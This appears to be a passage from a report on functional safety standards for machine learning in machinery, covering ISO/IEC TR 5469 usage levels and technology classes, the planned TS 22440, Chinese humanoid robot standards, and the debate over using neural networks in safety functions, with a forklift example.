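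China has moved faster on performance. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) describes six national standards for humanoid robots that take effect on 1 April 2027. They suggest a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s near people and require robots to update data on their own posture at least 200 times a second. A speed limit reduces the harm when a robot walks into somebody, but it does little about the robot falling. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that China's industry ministry announced a consultation on 2 December 2026 on plans for mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, describes a new international standard for testing how well walking robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles.

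### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 helps engineers decide how much evidence a learned component needs. It classifies the component by how its use could affect safety and by whether known methods can establish that it is safe. The table gives the usage levels, with examples for the forklift.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network that detects people and applies the brakes |
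| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no such decisions | A network that looks for early signs of a scanner fault |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that generates the braking program |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A steering network that influences how often the scanner must stop the truck |
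| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network that predicts when the battery will need replacing |

Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can supplement them with additional requirements and methods that make them sufficient. For class III, no known methods are sufficient. One component can contain several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

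At level D, existing methods are enough for every class, and the component may keep learning during operation. At all other levels, learning must end before the machine goes into use, class II technology needs appropriate additional requirements, and the report offers no solution for class III.

Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to claim level D. That claim can be wrong even if the scanner is completely separate from the steering network. If the network drives towards people ten times as often as a good driver would, a failed scanner has ten times as many chances to lead to an injury. TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of level C.

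Flehmig and colleagues' design is a borderline case. Their system forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship is refuelling, and an independent emergency shutdown acts if the concentration becomes dangerous. They assign the forecast to level D because it cannot interfere with the shutdown. But the forecast is meant to help operators act before a shutdown becomes necessary, so it affects how often the shutdown has to work. Level C therefore seems to fit better.

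TR 5469 contains only guidance. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to provide requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. Engineers are to use it together with the existing functional safety standards, so it will not replace the performance levels. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

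### Should machine learning stay out of safety functions?

Engineers who want to keep machine learning out of safety functions argue that these functions should be simple enough to verify completely. Nesti and colleagues treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition and build the safety channel without them. Some functional safety standards expressly forbid AI, according to TR 5469. *AI at work* (2021) notes that an earlier ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI referred only to classic devices, such as light barriers, for safety-critical functions. If safety never depends on the network, the manufacturer can also retrain it without having to produce all the evidence for the safety function again.

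IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, explains the concern behind this position. Safety arguments traditionally rely on showing that a system behaves deterministically and is safe in all its functions. AI developers use very different methods from those that safety standards recommend, so they cannot show compliance in the usual way. IET recommends precaution where there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe. It says that alternative safety arguments will be needed, but does not conclude that AI must be excluded.

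The working group behind TS 22440, which includes AI specialists and functional safety engineers, takes the other position. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* says the series should help developers integrate AI into safety functions by explaining the risks and how to control them. TR 5469 supports this on the grounds that AI may offer new ways to reduce risk. For example, a light barrier cannot recognise a person crouching among pallets. On this view, a ban leaves that person unprotected whenever no conventional device can detect them, and it encourages manufacturers to describe a network as having no safety function when people in fact depend on it.

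The case for exclusion is stronger where a conventional device can control the hazard at an acceptable cost. A laser scanner in an aisle is easier to verify than a neural network that detects pedestrians, and the experiments with filters provide no evidence that a learned monitor is close to matching it. Where no such device exists, admission under strict requirements is better than a ban. However, those requirements are unfinished, and nobody has yet proposed a sufficient set for class III technology.

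Manufacturers can sometimes combine a conventional monitor with a learned one. The forklift could use a conventional scanner for the stop and a camera network to slow down earlier when it recognises a person. The network would then add protection without the safety case depending on it. But if the manufacturer later shrinks the scanner's field to avoid needless stops, reasoning that the network has already slowed the truck, the safety case will depend on the network. The network will then need the evidence required for a safety function.
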